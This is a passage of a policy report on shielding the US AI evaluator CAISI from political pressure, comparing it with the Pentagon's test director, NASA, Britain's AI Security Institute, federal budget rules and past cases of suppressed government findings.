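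The office still reports to Congress, though DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March, after the January deadline. On 30 July the new director, Amy Henninger, ended public access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, restricting them to people with a military identity card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. That is a real danger with a large archive, although anyone who wanted these reports had years to copy them. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, replied that a 2011 law requires the Pentagon to post unclassified reports to Congress online.

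The Pentagon says the director made this decision herself. At her nomination hearing, Warren had asked her to promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible, and she had answered, "Yes, Senator. To the maximum extent possible." Section 139 is much better at protecting a director who wants to speak up than at getting a reluctant one to do so.

### NASA's second chain of command

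NASA created its direct line after the space shuttle Columbia accident in 2003. During the launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers dropped the request. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements and could also waive them, while its managers were under pressure to keep to a launch schedule. The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control the requirements and decide whether to grant waivers. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule.

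NASA first gave this authority to selected senior engineers under its chief engineer. In 2006 it replaced that system with one that works mainly through its field centers. A programme manager still directs the daily work, but the engineers have a separate line for technical disputes, through their center's engineering leaders to the chief engineer. Safety specialists and doctors have similar lines. If a manager and an engineer cannot agree, each takes the dispute up one level, and it can go as high as NASA's administrator. The board had wanted a cleaner separation, since the center directors who oversee the engineers also want their centers to win work from the programmes.

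In June 2006, two senior NASA officials objected to a shuttle launch in front of the administrator, Michael Griffin. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not fight the decision further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

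Griffin took the risk knowing that two of his most senior technical officials opposed it, and he explained his reasons in public. The engineers who worried about Columbia never got their concern to the head of the agency. The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin judged the odds correctly.

Commerce could copy part of this without a new law. The Secretary could order that if CAISI objects in writing to a decision by the export-control bureau, his office must settle the matter. That would have suited the Fable case, where the evaluator and the officials with legal power over the model were in the same department. It would do nothing about pressure from the Treasury or the White House.

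### Britain's institute

The British AI Security Institute began without a statute, as a new taskforce on advanced AI whose chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair in June 2023. His advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, and Paul Christiano, who now leads AI safety at CAISI. In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

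Formally, the UK institute is placed much like CAISI, in a department that aims to grow its country's technology industry. Its better access seems to come largely from people who hold a second post or used to hold a useful one. Jade Leung also works for the prime minister, and Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and contributes to regulation. When a tester already advises the prime minister, they can take a finding to Downing Street without invoking a right of access.

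The White House could arrange something similar by making one of CAISI's scientists a part-time adviser to Kratsios at OSTP. This would be simpler than moving CAISI, and the scientist would stay in daily contact with the tests. But such an arrangement lasts only as long as the people in it work well together. Britain's links survived Sunak's defeat in 2024 because the next government also wanted them.

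Britain's arrangement has also faced an easier test than an American one would. Most of the strongest models come from American companies, so a warning from the institute seldom threatens a British firm's launch, although Google DeepMind, based in London, is a large exception. British ministers have therefore had less reason to resent their evaluator than an American Commerce secretary would.

### The case for putting it into law

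British critics have focused on the institute's dependence on developers. In May 2024 the House of Commons committee on science and technology said it was concerned by suggestions that the institute could not get some models to test before release, although leading companies had agreed to this at a summit the previous November. The committee asked the government to name any companies that refused. Without a statute, the institute cannot require tests, and a developer with a worrying model has the most reason to decline one.

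The other argument is that ministers can change what such a body works on. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute in 2025, the government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle needed no vote in Parliament to narrow its work. Lutnick had the same freedom with CAISI. Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of it.

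In November 2024, Kyle promised legislation to make the companies' testing commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. He moved to another department in September 2025 without introducing a bill.

Binding commitments would reduce the institute's dependence on developers without changing its place in government. Arm's-length status would give it more distance from ministers, but it might lose some of the informal contact that makes it influential. Any statute has drawbacks, since a legal definition of an advanced model can go out of date within months, and companies that now send engineers to meetings might start sending lawyers. The power to demand a model looks worth those drawbacks, because connections in Downing Street cannot force an unwilling company to hand one over. The case for arm's-length status is weaker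 while ministers are listening to the institute.

### The access clause in H.R. 9363

U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill on CAISI would give its director a direct line by law. Under the draft of 16 June 2026, the director "shall be included in any interagency process convened by the Executive Office" on AI policy. The director could also send assessments and recommendations related to CAISI's duties directly to the National Security Council and OSTP.

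H.R. 9363 would require White House officials to include the director in their meetings, but not to read or answer what the director sends them. Its wording is also weaker than that of section 139, which states that the Pentagon's test director needs nobody's approval. The bill uses only the word "directly", so a Secretary of Commerce could insist on seeing an assessment first and then argue that it had still gone to the White House directly.

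| | Pentagon test director | CAISI director under H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The President, with the Senate's consent | The Secretary of Commerce, through the head of NIST |
| Direct line | To the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense | To the National Security Council and OSTP |
| Place in White House talks | None in section 139 | Yes, on AI policy |
| Access to data | A right to the services' test results and records | Whatever developers agree to share |
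| Yearly report to Congress | From the director | From the Secretary |
| Decision that must wait for a finding | Full production of a major weapon | None |

In June 2026, the clause would probably have helped most before Trump signed his executive order. If White House staff consulted the agencies on the draft, that was an interagency process on AI policy, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, would have had a right to take part. He could have held back the testing announcement that the White House disliked and objected when the drafters left CAISI out. The same would apply to National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, in which Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The clause would not have covered a private approach to the President like the one David Sacks reportedly made.

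A direct line would have helped less after the signing. Trump gave the testing framework and the classified benchmarks to the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security. These departments are outside the Executive Office, so Fall would have had no right to attend meetings they convened. A White House lawyer might have let him attend because the President had ordered the work, but could also have kept CAISI out of the discussion that set the threshold for a covered model.

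OSTP and the National Cyber Director's office both dealt with OpenAI in the talks over GPT-5.6. A written assessment under the clause would have reached OSTP but not the National Cyber Director's office, which the clause does not mention.

It is harder to tell whether a direct line would have helped in the Fable case. Fall could have sent his results to the National Security Council and OSTP before the controls took effect. But the list of officials who weighed in, which Transformer took from Politico, does not identify anyone as being from OSTP or the Council's staff. Bessent has a seat on the Council by law, so the staff could have passed the results to him if they had thought it worthwhile. White House aides could also have kept Fall out of the meetings by saying that restricting one company's model was enforcement of export law, not AI policy.

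The clause's oddest omission is that it would send CAISI's findings directly to the White House without guaranteeing CAISI a hearing with the Secretary of Commerce, even though Secretary Lutnick signed the order against Anthropic. The Pentagon's test director is guaranteed a hearing with the Secretary of Defense, who makes the final decision on the weapon being tested.

Congress could fix much of this with a few lines that add the Secretary, the Treasury and the National Cyber Director to the addressees, cover talks led by other departments, and copy the Pentagon's wording on approval. Saxena reported that Obernolte said in September the AI bills could be combined into one for a floor vote in December, so he still had a chance to make these changes.

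A rule requiring officials to have CAISI's assessment before they restrict or clear a model would do more than any of these changes, but would be harder to pass. It would have to allow for emergencies, perhaps by giving CAISI a day to report what it knows. Developers would also see CAISI differently, and may be less willing to volunteer their models once every decision about a launch has to wait for its report. Obernolte's bill denies the director any regulatory power partly to reassure these companies.

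## Protecting the evaluator's budget

H.R. 9363's access clause would get CAISI's director into White House meetings but would not fund testers. Their money comes through the federal budget process, where officials who may never have read a CAISI report help decide how many models it can test. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, Congress gave CAISI $10 million, about half of one percent of what it gave NIST.

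### The path of a request

CAISI's head first asks the director of NIST for money, in competition with NIST's other programmes. The Department of Commerce then aligns NIST's request with the Secretary's priorities, and the White House budget office aligns it with the President's (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The director, the department and the budget office can each cut the amount for CAISI. Congress usually doesn't learn what CAISI first asked for, because agencies keep these negotiations confidential.

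The President then sends Congress one request for the whole government. Appropriations committees in the House and Senate write spending bills, which can raise or lower CAISI's amount or attach conditions. After the two chambers agree and the President signs, NIST drafts a spending plan, Commerce and the budget office review it, and Congress approves it before the money reaches NIST, according to a chart in Szakal's (2025) *NIST Budget Update*. The Secretary and the budget office therefore each get two chances to cut, delay or redirect CAISI's money.

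The process is also slow. In June 2026, NIST was already planning for fiscal 2028, which begins more than 15 months later, though nobody could yet know which models would need testing then.

### A ceiling of $10 million

CAISI has no budget account of its own; its money is part of NIST's research account, under a heading for artificial intelligence. In the statement explaining the fiscal 2026 act, lawmakers set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to" $10 million of it for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still follow the statement. These statements are usually not legally binding, although agencies seldom defy the committees that fund them.

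Moving money between purposes within an account is called reprogramming. Commerce's annual spending acts have long required the department to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before a reprogramming that cuts a programme's money by 10%. How well this protects CAISI depends on what counts as a programme. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, the Senate Appropriations Committee counts any item with a dollar amount in a spending act or the accompanying reports. CAISI is a programme by that test, so Commerce would have to give notice before taking $1 million from it. If only NIST's $56 million AI heading counted, the director could move up to $5.6 million, more than half of CAISI's budget, without telling Congress.

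### The fiscal 2027 request

In spring 2026 Trump asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of an $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal give $28 million, apparently because they added an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. NIST did not explain why its base is $1 million higher than the figure in the lawmakers' statement.

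About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". A budget request can therefore influence what an evaluator studies as well as how much it does. NIST promised eight published evaluation reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. In June, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. If CAISI complies, it could miss the publication target in the President's budget.

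The only programme increase in NIST's request was for CAISI. NIST's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly because the fiscal 2026 total included $663 million for one-off projects chosen by members of Congress. But the request would also cut quantum science by 32% and biotechnology by 35%. The biotechnology cut could make CAISI's work harder, because CAISI may need NIST's biologists to judge whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

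Congress had protected NIST a year earlier. Trump sought $831.9 million for the agency in NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a cut of about $628 million, but lawmakers rejected most of his proposed science cuts, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. NIST's laboratory programmes received $843.9 million, only slightly less than before. For fiscal 2027, however, House appropriators proposed $725.4 million for the laboratories, less than Trump requested. At that level, NIST would probably have to take money from its other scientists' work to fund CAISI's growth.

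CAISI was probably still spending at its old rate in early December, more than two months into the fiscal year in which it had hoped to fill 34 new posts. Congress had not passed any regular fiscal 2027 spending bill when the year began on 1 October, and stopgap laws normally don't let agencies expand. The current stopgap law funds the government until 11 December, largely at fiscal 2026 levels for the military construction programmes described in The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Senate appropriators released their drafts in November, but their chair, Susan Collins, had not announced when the committee would debate them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

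### The loan and the British comparison

Transformer's estimate of about $15 million for CAISI's 2026 funding includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs to help agencies improve their computer systems. In February 2024 that agency began requiring borrowers to repay at least half of new loans, and in May 2025 it began to favor full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If CAISI had to repay all $10 million over five years, it would owe $2 million a year, a fifth of its appropriation.

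NIST may already have drawn some of the loan. It recorded a $4.3 million transfer from the General Services Administration for IT modernization in fiscal 2025 and expected none in 2026 or 2027. NIST did not identify the transfer as CAISI's loan, but its source and purpose match the loan's.

The loan also explains why estimates of Britain's funding advantage differ. Transformer wrote that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The institute has advertised a budget of £66 million a year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million, which includes the loan, and eight times NIST's $11 million base. Comparisons that give eight therefore seem to leave out the loan. Eight better reflects the funding CAISI can count on, because the loan runs out and CAISI must repay some of it.

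Transformer also reported that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. Its budget is almost six times as large, so it can spend considerably more per person, for example on computing or outside research.

### What the money buys

NIST's hiring plan for the fiscal 2027 increase can help estimate how many staff these budgets would fund. The 34 new posts have an average salary of about $145,500. NIST expected them to be vacant for about a quarter of the year, so it counted them as 25 full-time employees. Pay and benefits would cost about $203,000 per full-time employee. The whole increase, including equipment and contracts, comes to about $642,000 per full-time employee.

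| Yearly budget | Staff if all the money went on pay and benefits | Staff at the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (fiscal 2026 appropriation) | 49 | 16 |
| $15 million (with half the loan) | 74 | 23 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | 98 | 31 |
| $27 million (fiscal 2027 request) | 133 | 42 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | 492 | 156 |

The real number should fall between the two columns, because CAISI cannot spend everything on pay and some of the equipment in the request would last for years. Either way, $10 million pays for a small team to cover all of CAISI's duties.

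The new posts in NIST's plan would pay at most $169,279, far below what an AI company offers. H.R. 9363 would let CAISI pay up to 15 experts as much as the Vice President earns, about $290,000. Paying 15 people that much instead of $169,279 would add about $1.8 million before benefits, or 9% of the $20 million in the bill.

### The $20 million authorization

Obernolte told Kratsios in July that he believes CAISI will need "closer to $100 million a year". FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that amount in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could know exactly how much CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it.

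Transformer's sources gave a more practical reason, a House procedural rule under which a bill like this one cannot authorize more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million. They said the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which does not quite match FedScoop's account. But members often bring up an amendment they know cannot succeed, to put a number on record, and then withdraw it. The appropriators' ceiling seems to have been the obstacle, since both parties wanted to give CAISI more.

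The bill would authorize $20 million for CAISI, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. An authorization permits a programme and suggests its funding, while only an appropriation provides money. Congress could later appropriate $10 million, or nothing. CAISI has received money so far without its own authorization because NIST already has broad legal powers to do research.

The bill could even limit CAISI's funding, because it authorizes $20 million, less than the $27 million Trump requested. House rules let a member object to an appropriation that exceeds its authorization. The House often waives those rules, but CAISI's supporters would need a waiver every year.

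The dates in H.R. 9363 also look inconsistent. The bill authorizes money for six fiscal years, 2027 to 2032, but would expire five years after enactment. This is mainly because a five-year period that starts partway through fiscal 2027 ends partway through fiscal 2032. If Trump signed the bill in mid-December 2026, it would expire in mid-December 2031, with more than nine months of fiscal 2032 left. NIST could then keep running the center without a statute, as it does now, but the special pay scale and the access clause would lapse.

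The bill would also require the Secretary to report CAISI's budget to Congress within 90 days of the President's request. The reports would go to the House and Senate committees that oversee science, not to the appropriations committees, which provide the money.

### Money that Congress approves and nobody spends

The administration can also hold back money after Congress has appropriated it. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a President who asks Congress to cancel spending can withhold the money for 45 days of its session while Congress decides. If Congress does not agree, the President must release the money.

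In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the end of the 45 days Congress has to consider such a request. The Government Accountability Office considers this tactic, called a pocket rescission, illegal, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion of the aid frozen while a lawsuit continued. The accountability office also found that year that the administration had unlawfully withheld money from several domestic programmes, but its findings could not by themselves make officials spend the money.

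CAISI has some protection against a pocket rescission because it is in NIST. Congress normally makes NIST's research money available until NIST spends it, so the President cannot withhold it until it expires. NIST carried $81 million in its research account from fiscal 2025 into fiscal 2026. By contrast, most of the money for Commerce's trade promotion bureau lasts one year. A November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would let the bureau keep only $102 million of its $590 million for a second year.

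Even funds that never expire can reach an evaluator too late. Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 23 January 2026, but Gates and Szakal still listed NIST's spending plan as under executive-branch review in late March. NIST had also committed only $38.2 million of its $51 million for AI in fiscal 2025. NIST did not explain the gap in its submission, though a government-wide hiring freeze that year probably contributed. During a six-month delay, CAISI would lose little money, but developers could release several models that it had no staff to test.

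### A separate line

Congress could give CAISI its own line in the spending act, with "not less than" instead of "up to". The Senate's November draft does this for another small Commerce programme, reserving at least $16.4 million to enforce trade rules against China. A minimum in the act's text would bind the director of NIST and the Secretary in a way that the present statement does not. But opponents could find the line easily and cut it.

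A separate appropriations account would give the evaluator's budget more protection. An office inside a department can have one, as Commerce's export-control bureau does. But a separate account does not protect staff from cuts. The Pentagon's test office has had its own account for years, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still cut its staff in 2025.

### Telling Congress what the evaluator asked for

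Congress has twice tried to stop superiors from hiding a technical agency's estimate of its own needs. Under the National Cancer Act of 1971, the director of the National Cancer Institute sends a yearly budget estimate directly to the President, who passes it to Congress. The director's superiors, the director of the National Institutes of Health and the Secretary of Health and Human Services, can comment on the estimate but cannot change it.

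The National Cancer Institute's budget estimate, which goes directly to the president, helps more to show a shortfall than to close it. For fiscal 2025 the institute asked for about $11.5 billion and received about $7.2 billion. Direct submission also did not stop Trump from proposing a cut of more than a third for the following year. A small AI evaluator could expect to do worse, because it would lack the powerful patient groups that support cancer research.

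The National Transportation Safety Board, which sits outside the departments, has a similar right. When it sends its budget request to the President or his budget office, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. Congress gave the Board about $140 million in fiscal 2024, though publicity around plane crashes probably helped it get that money more than this rule did.

Congress could give CAISI the same right without moving it. Appropriators would then see whether CAISI had asked for $27 million or for much more before NIST, Commerce and the budget office changed the figure. This would help most when an administration wants to underfund its evaluator. It would have helped less in 2026, when the administration asked for an increase and Congress was slow to provide it.

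Making CAISI an independent agency outside Commerce would remove only some of the people who can delay its money, because the budget office would still oversee its spending. An evaluator inside Congress would be better protected, since the President must include Congress's own budget requests in his budget unchanged.

### Fees and customers

CAISI could depend less on appropriations if it charged fees for its work. The Patent and Trademark Office, also in Commerce, was expected to cover its entire $4.96 billion budget with fees in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). But Congress decides how much of the fee money the office may spend, and in the 1990s and 2000s it let hundreds of millions of dollars in patent fees go to other purposes.

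AI developers can refuse to let CAISI test their models, whereas inventors who want an American patent have to go to the Patent Office. If each developer paid for its own tests, CAISI would therefore have a financial reason not to upset it. Congress could avoid most of that problem by charging every large developer a fee, whether or not CAISI tested its models. Splitting $100 million a year equally among the five companies with testing agreements would cost each $20 million. The companies might still lobby Congress to lower the fee after an unwelcome report, but none could cut CAISI's budget by refusing a test.

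Other agencies could also pay CAISI for work they need, as they already pay NIST's laboratories. The NSA might pay for cyber tests and Homeland Security for tests related to chemical weapons. Having several customers would make CAISI less dependent on Commerce, and their payments would be good evidence that its findings are useful. But these agencies would also choose the questions, and one that disliked an answer could stop paying. Their money would therefore suit extra projects better than the salaries of permanent staff.

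### Whether White House support has brought money

So far, White House support has brought CAISI a larger budget request but no larger appropriation. In spring 2026, the President's budget office approved the proposed increase while seeking deep cuts to the rest of NIST. Three CAISI officials were reportedly due to start answering to Kratsios and Cairncross months later, so the new reporting line cannot explain the approval. OSTP's own small budget has stayed flat since fiscal 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

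Commerce's export-control bureau did much better than CAISI without moving to the White House. Trump asked to raise its budget from $235 million to $450 million, an increase more than 13 times as large as CAISI's. Senate appropriators proposed $414.2 million in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Both parties care about the controls the bureau enforces on chips and other technology, which probably explains more of its success than its separate budget account does.

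## Protecting the findings and the director who signs them

A larger budget would let CAISI test more models, but a superior who disliked a result could still suppress it or dismiss the person who signed it. Both happened in 1953 at NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, which was also part of the Department of Commerce. After the bureau's scientists tested a powder for car batteries and found it worthless, the Secretary of Commerce forced out their director.

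### The battery additive AD-X2

Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, sold AD-X2 as a way to revive worn-out car batteries. Chemists at the National Bureau of Standards found that it was mostly magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, salts they had already tested in batteries without finding any benefit. The Bureau normally avoided condemning a brand by name, but in 1950 its director let the National Better Business Bureau publish the Bureau of Standards' view of AD-X2, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history. Ritchie complained of unfair treatment, and his distributors got 28 senators and a congressman to write to the Bureau of Standards.

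Allen Astin, who became acting director in 1951, tried to end the dispute with a test based on Ritchie's own procedure. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024) recounts that he supervised it himself in May 1952. The staff treated half the batteries with AD-X2, and only Astin knew which. Afterwards a panel that included Ritchie's experts inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell them apart. The Bureau reported that the powder did nothing useful. Ritchie rejected the result because the testers had changed one of his rules about when to replace acid with water. Astin thought they had agreed on the change, but nobody had put it in writing.

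That December the staff of the Senate's small business committee announced that tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supported Ritchie. The MIT scientists had used acid so weak that it is found only in nearly flat batteries, and had drawn no conclusion about the product's commercial value. The Bureau's staff repeated the work and could confirm only one of the eight reported effects, smaller bubbles during charging, which made no difference to a car. But newspaper readers saw two respected laboratories in disagreement.

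Sinclair Weeks, a businessman who became Secretary of Commerce in early 1953, asked an assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, to investigate. Sheaffer was furious that the Bureau had sent a House committee a statement on additives without telling him, and on 4 March he barred the Bureau from giving the public any more information about them. The department's publications chief told the Bureau to burn its main circular on additives, but settled for locking the copies away. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory copied the underlying data to preserve it. On 24 March Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation.

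Weeks told senators that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place". His better argument was that a mistaken report from the Bureau could ruin a small company that couldn't afford its own experts. CAISI could do the same to a small AI developer if it got a test wrong, which is a good reason to give companies a right of reply and a second test. Weeks instead removed the Bureau's director before anyone had shown that its tests were wrong.

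Newspapers and scientific societies took Astin's side. History Today's *AD-X2* describes how the Bureau's staff found flowers at the gate on 3 April, with a card in his memory. As many as 400 staff threatened to quit, and the head of the Bureau's weapons work warned that Astin's dismissal had put his whole programme at risk. Censures from dozens of scientific organisations forced Weeks to back down, according to Martin's *Acid Test*, a history of the affair.

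Weeks kept Astin on temporarily while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the battery tests, a review Astin had proposed before he lost his job. In August Weeks reinstated him permanently without waiting for the result. That autumn the Academy's committee reported that the Bureau's work was sound and that AD-X2 had no merit. Sheaffer resigned, and Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

The director fared better than the publication. NIST's historian found no sign that anyone ever lifted the ban on the circular. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated two days before Astin was due to leave, is marked "administratively restricted". NIST approved it for public release only in October 2015, probably in a bulk clearance of old files.

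An earlier dispute ended more mildly. In 1945 Astin's predecessor, Edward Condon, wrote to two magazines to correct their praise for a waterproofing paint called Aquella, and the Bureau sent copies of his letter to more than 20,000 people who asked. After would-be dealers complained, Secretary Henry Wallace retracted the letter, and the Bureau sent out a summary of its test results instead. Wallace withdrew the director's interpretation but left the public the data, whereas Sheaffer's ban took away both.

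Scientists could defend Astin only because the Bureau's circular had been in print for two years and they could judge the chemistry for themselves. Compared with the Bureau, CAISI has far fewer staff who could threaten to quit, and no weapons programme that the Pentagon would miss.

### Hurricane Dorian and the scientific-integrity policy

On 1 September 2019 Trump tweeted that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, among other states. Twenty minutes later the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham told the public that Alabama would see no impacts. The Weather Service belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), another Commerce agency. Five days later NOAA issued an unsigned statement that backed Trump and criticised the Birmingham office. Wilbur Ross, then Secretary of Commerce, had telephoned Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, before the statement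 was issued, according to an Associated Press story carried by Click2Houston.

NOAA commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to investigate, and in 2020 the academy's panel concluded that Jacobs and his communications director, Julie Roberts, had broken NOAA's scientific-integrity policy twice, by releasing a statement that damaged the agency's reputation for independence and by not letting the Birmingham forecasters review it. NOAA's *Memo for the Record* (2022) sets out the second complaint. The panel also found that senior Commerce officials had drafted the statement and that its development was "not based on science" (The Hill, *Report finds NOAA ‘sharpiegate’ statement ‘not based on science’ but political influence*).

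In *Review of NAPA's Findings Regarding Scientific Integrity*, Jacobs (2022) defended the statement as a way of reconciling two accurate messages, arguing that the storm had a small but real chance of affecting southeast Alabama. He had a point about the forecast, but the main problem was the attack on the Birmingham office. CNN (2020) reported that he and Roberts had twice recommended cutting the reference to Birmingham, then released the statement when the drafters left it in. They seem to have known that the reference was a mistake and felt unable to refuse.

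The policy was weakest against the people applying the pressure. The panel did not extend its inquiry to the Commerce officials involved, and NOAA's official response recommended a department-wide policy that would also cover political appointees, according to the American Institute of Physics. The panel recommended training but no penalty for Jacobs or Roberts, Common Dreams (2020) reported. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General opened its own inquiry the day after the statement. Its findings, which blamed the department for running a flawed process and making NOAA issue the statement, came ten months later, in July 2020. In 2025 Trump chose Jacobs to lead NOAA again, and the Senate confirmed him.

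A similar policy at NIST would bind CAISI's staff but not the Secretary of Commerce or the White House. Ross's officials contradicted the Birmingham forecast in NOAA's name without suppressing it. Similarly, if the policy protected only CAISI's own reports, officials could still misdescribe them, so the testers would also need a right to see and answer any official statement about their findings.

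### What the Energy Information Administration may publish

Congress gave much stronger protection to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical office, which reports and forecasts energy production, use and prices. Under the U.S. Code, its administrator can collect and analyse information without approval from anyone else in the department. The protection for publication is wider, because no officer or employee of the United States, including White House staff, can require the administrator to get approval for "the substance" of a statistical or forecasting report. A Secretary of Energy who disagrees with a forecast of petrol prices therefore cannot insist on a lower one.

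Lawmakers also wanted outsiders to be able to catch mistakes. The EIA undergoes an annual professional audit of its performance. A 1976 rule, still in the U.S. Code, required the director of the EIA's forerunner to publish documentation with each report and check the methods regularly. Safeguards like these partly answer Weeks's complaint about a too-powerful laboratory, because they expose errors without letting a politician approve the conclusions.

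The EIA's right covers only the substance of a report, so a superior could still try to influence the timing or the press release. The administrator may publish but does not have to, and the President chooses the administrator with the Senate's consent, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Energy Information Administration*. The President could look for somebody unlikely to cause trouble. The right is also of little use without staff. In 2025 the EIA dropped that year's international outlook after losing more than 100 employees.

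### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Department of Labor, reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000. Within hours, Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her of faking the numbers. CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* reported that there was no evidence for this and that such revisions are normal as more employers answer the survey. McEntarfer was one year into a four-year term, according to AFP's *Trump names White House advisor Brett as replacement* (2026). The term gave her little protection because the law lets the President end it early.

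The release rules held up better. The bureau announces publication dates well in advance and compiles the figures by established methods. The commissioner is the only political appointee among about 2,000 staff, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Picks BLS Economist Brett Matsumoto To Head Agency*. The next jobs report after Trump removed the commissioner came out on schedule on 5 September and was worse, with only 22,000 new jobs.

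Her dismissal still did harm. The bureau had no permanent head for a year, and by early 2026 about a third of its leadership posts were empty, though tight budgets also contributed to its staffing problems. Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, to replace her, but the White House withdrew the nomination after economists on both left and right objected. Gurley and Ackerman reported in *Trump taps career staffer to lead statistics agency whose chief he fired* that William Beach, who ran the bureau in Trump's first term, said he was "relieved" when Trump turned to Brett Matsumoto, one of its own economists. It is harder to know whether the bureau's officials now hesitate to change a method when the change would lower the numbers.

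An AI evaluator could copy only some of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' protections. The bureau measures the same thing every month, so everyone would notice a missing jobs report. CAISI decides which models to test, what tasks to set and how many attempts to allow, and outsiders may never learn that a test took place. Its work therefore depends more on the director's judgement, and dismissing the director would do more damage.

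### Publication and appointment in H.R. 9363

Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law, H.R. 9363, includes a much weaker right to publish than the EIA's. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the director "may" publish any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". This would improve on current law, which gives CAISI's director no such choice. But the bill does not stop superiors from requiring their approval. A Secretary could still tell the director to publish nothing, as White House officials reportedly did in June 2026, and the director could only argue that the word "determines" leaves the decision to the director. A timid director could also keep every awkward result private without breaking the law.

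The substitute text includes an "integrity" clause that was not in Congress's first draft. It would require CAISI's publications to go through the internal review that NIST's laboratories use, as far as the director considers this "practicable and appropriate". Review by other scientists would improve the reports and help CAISI answer a complaint like Ritchie's. It would also give NIST's managers a chance to delay a report, although a determined director could skip the review. Arvind Raman now heads both NIST and CAISI, so under the clause he would be in charge of both the authors and the reviewers.

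CAISI could not make public anything a company had given it without the company's consent, and nobody could obtain it through a records request. This is reasonable for trade secrets, because few companies would otherwise hand over an unreleased model. But it is unclear whether the consent requirement covers test results. CAISI produces those itself, so on a narrow reading it could publish them. A company's lawyers would reply that the results reveal facts about a model the company had supplied, and a cautious government lawyer might well advise asking for consent.

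CAISI can download open Chinese models without asking anyone, so the consent rule would not apply to them. The bill could therefore keep CAISI's public reports focused on Chinese models. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence stating that CAISI's own results do not belong to the developer.

The Secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director within three months. The director must have relevant experience and be "qualified to provide advice and leadership", a standard almost any senior manager could claim to meet. The bill sets no term of office, no conditions for dismissal and no rule about who takes over, so a Secretary could still remove a director within days of appointment, as happened to Collin Burns.

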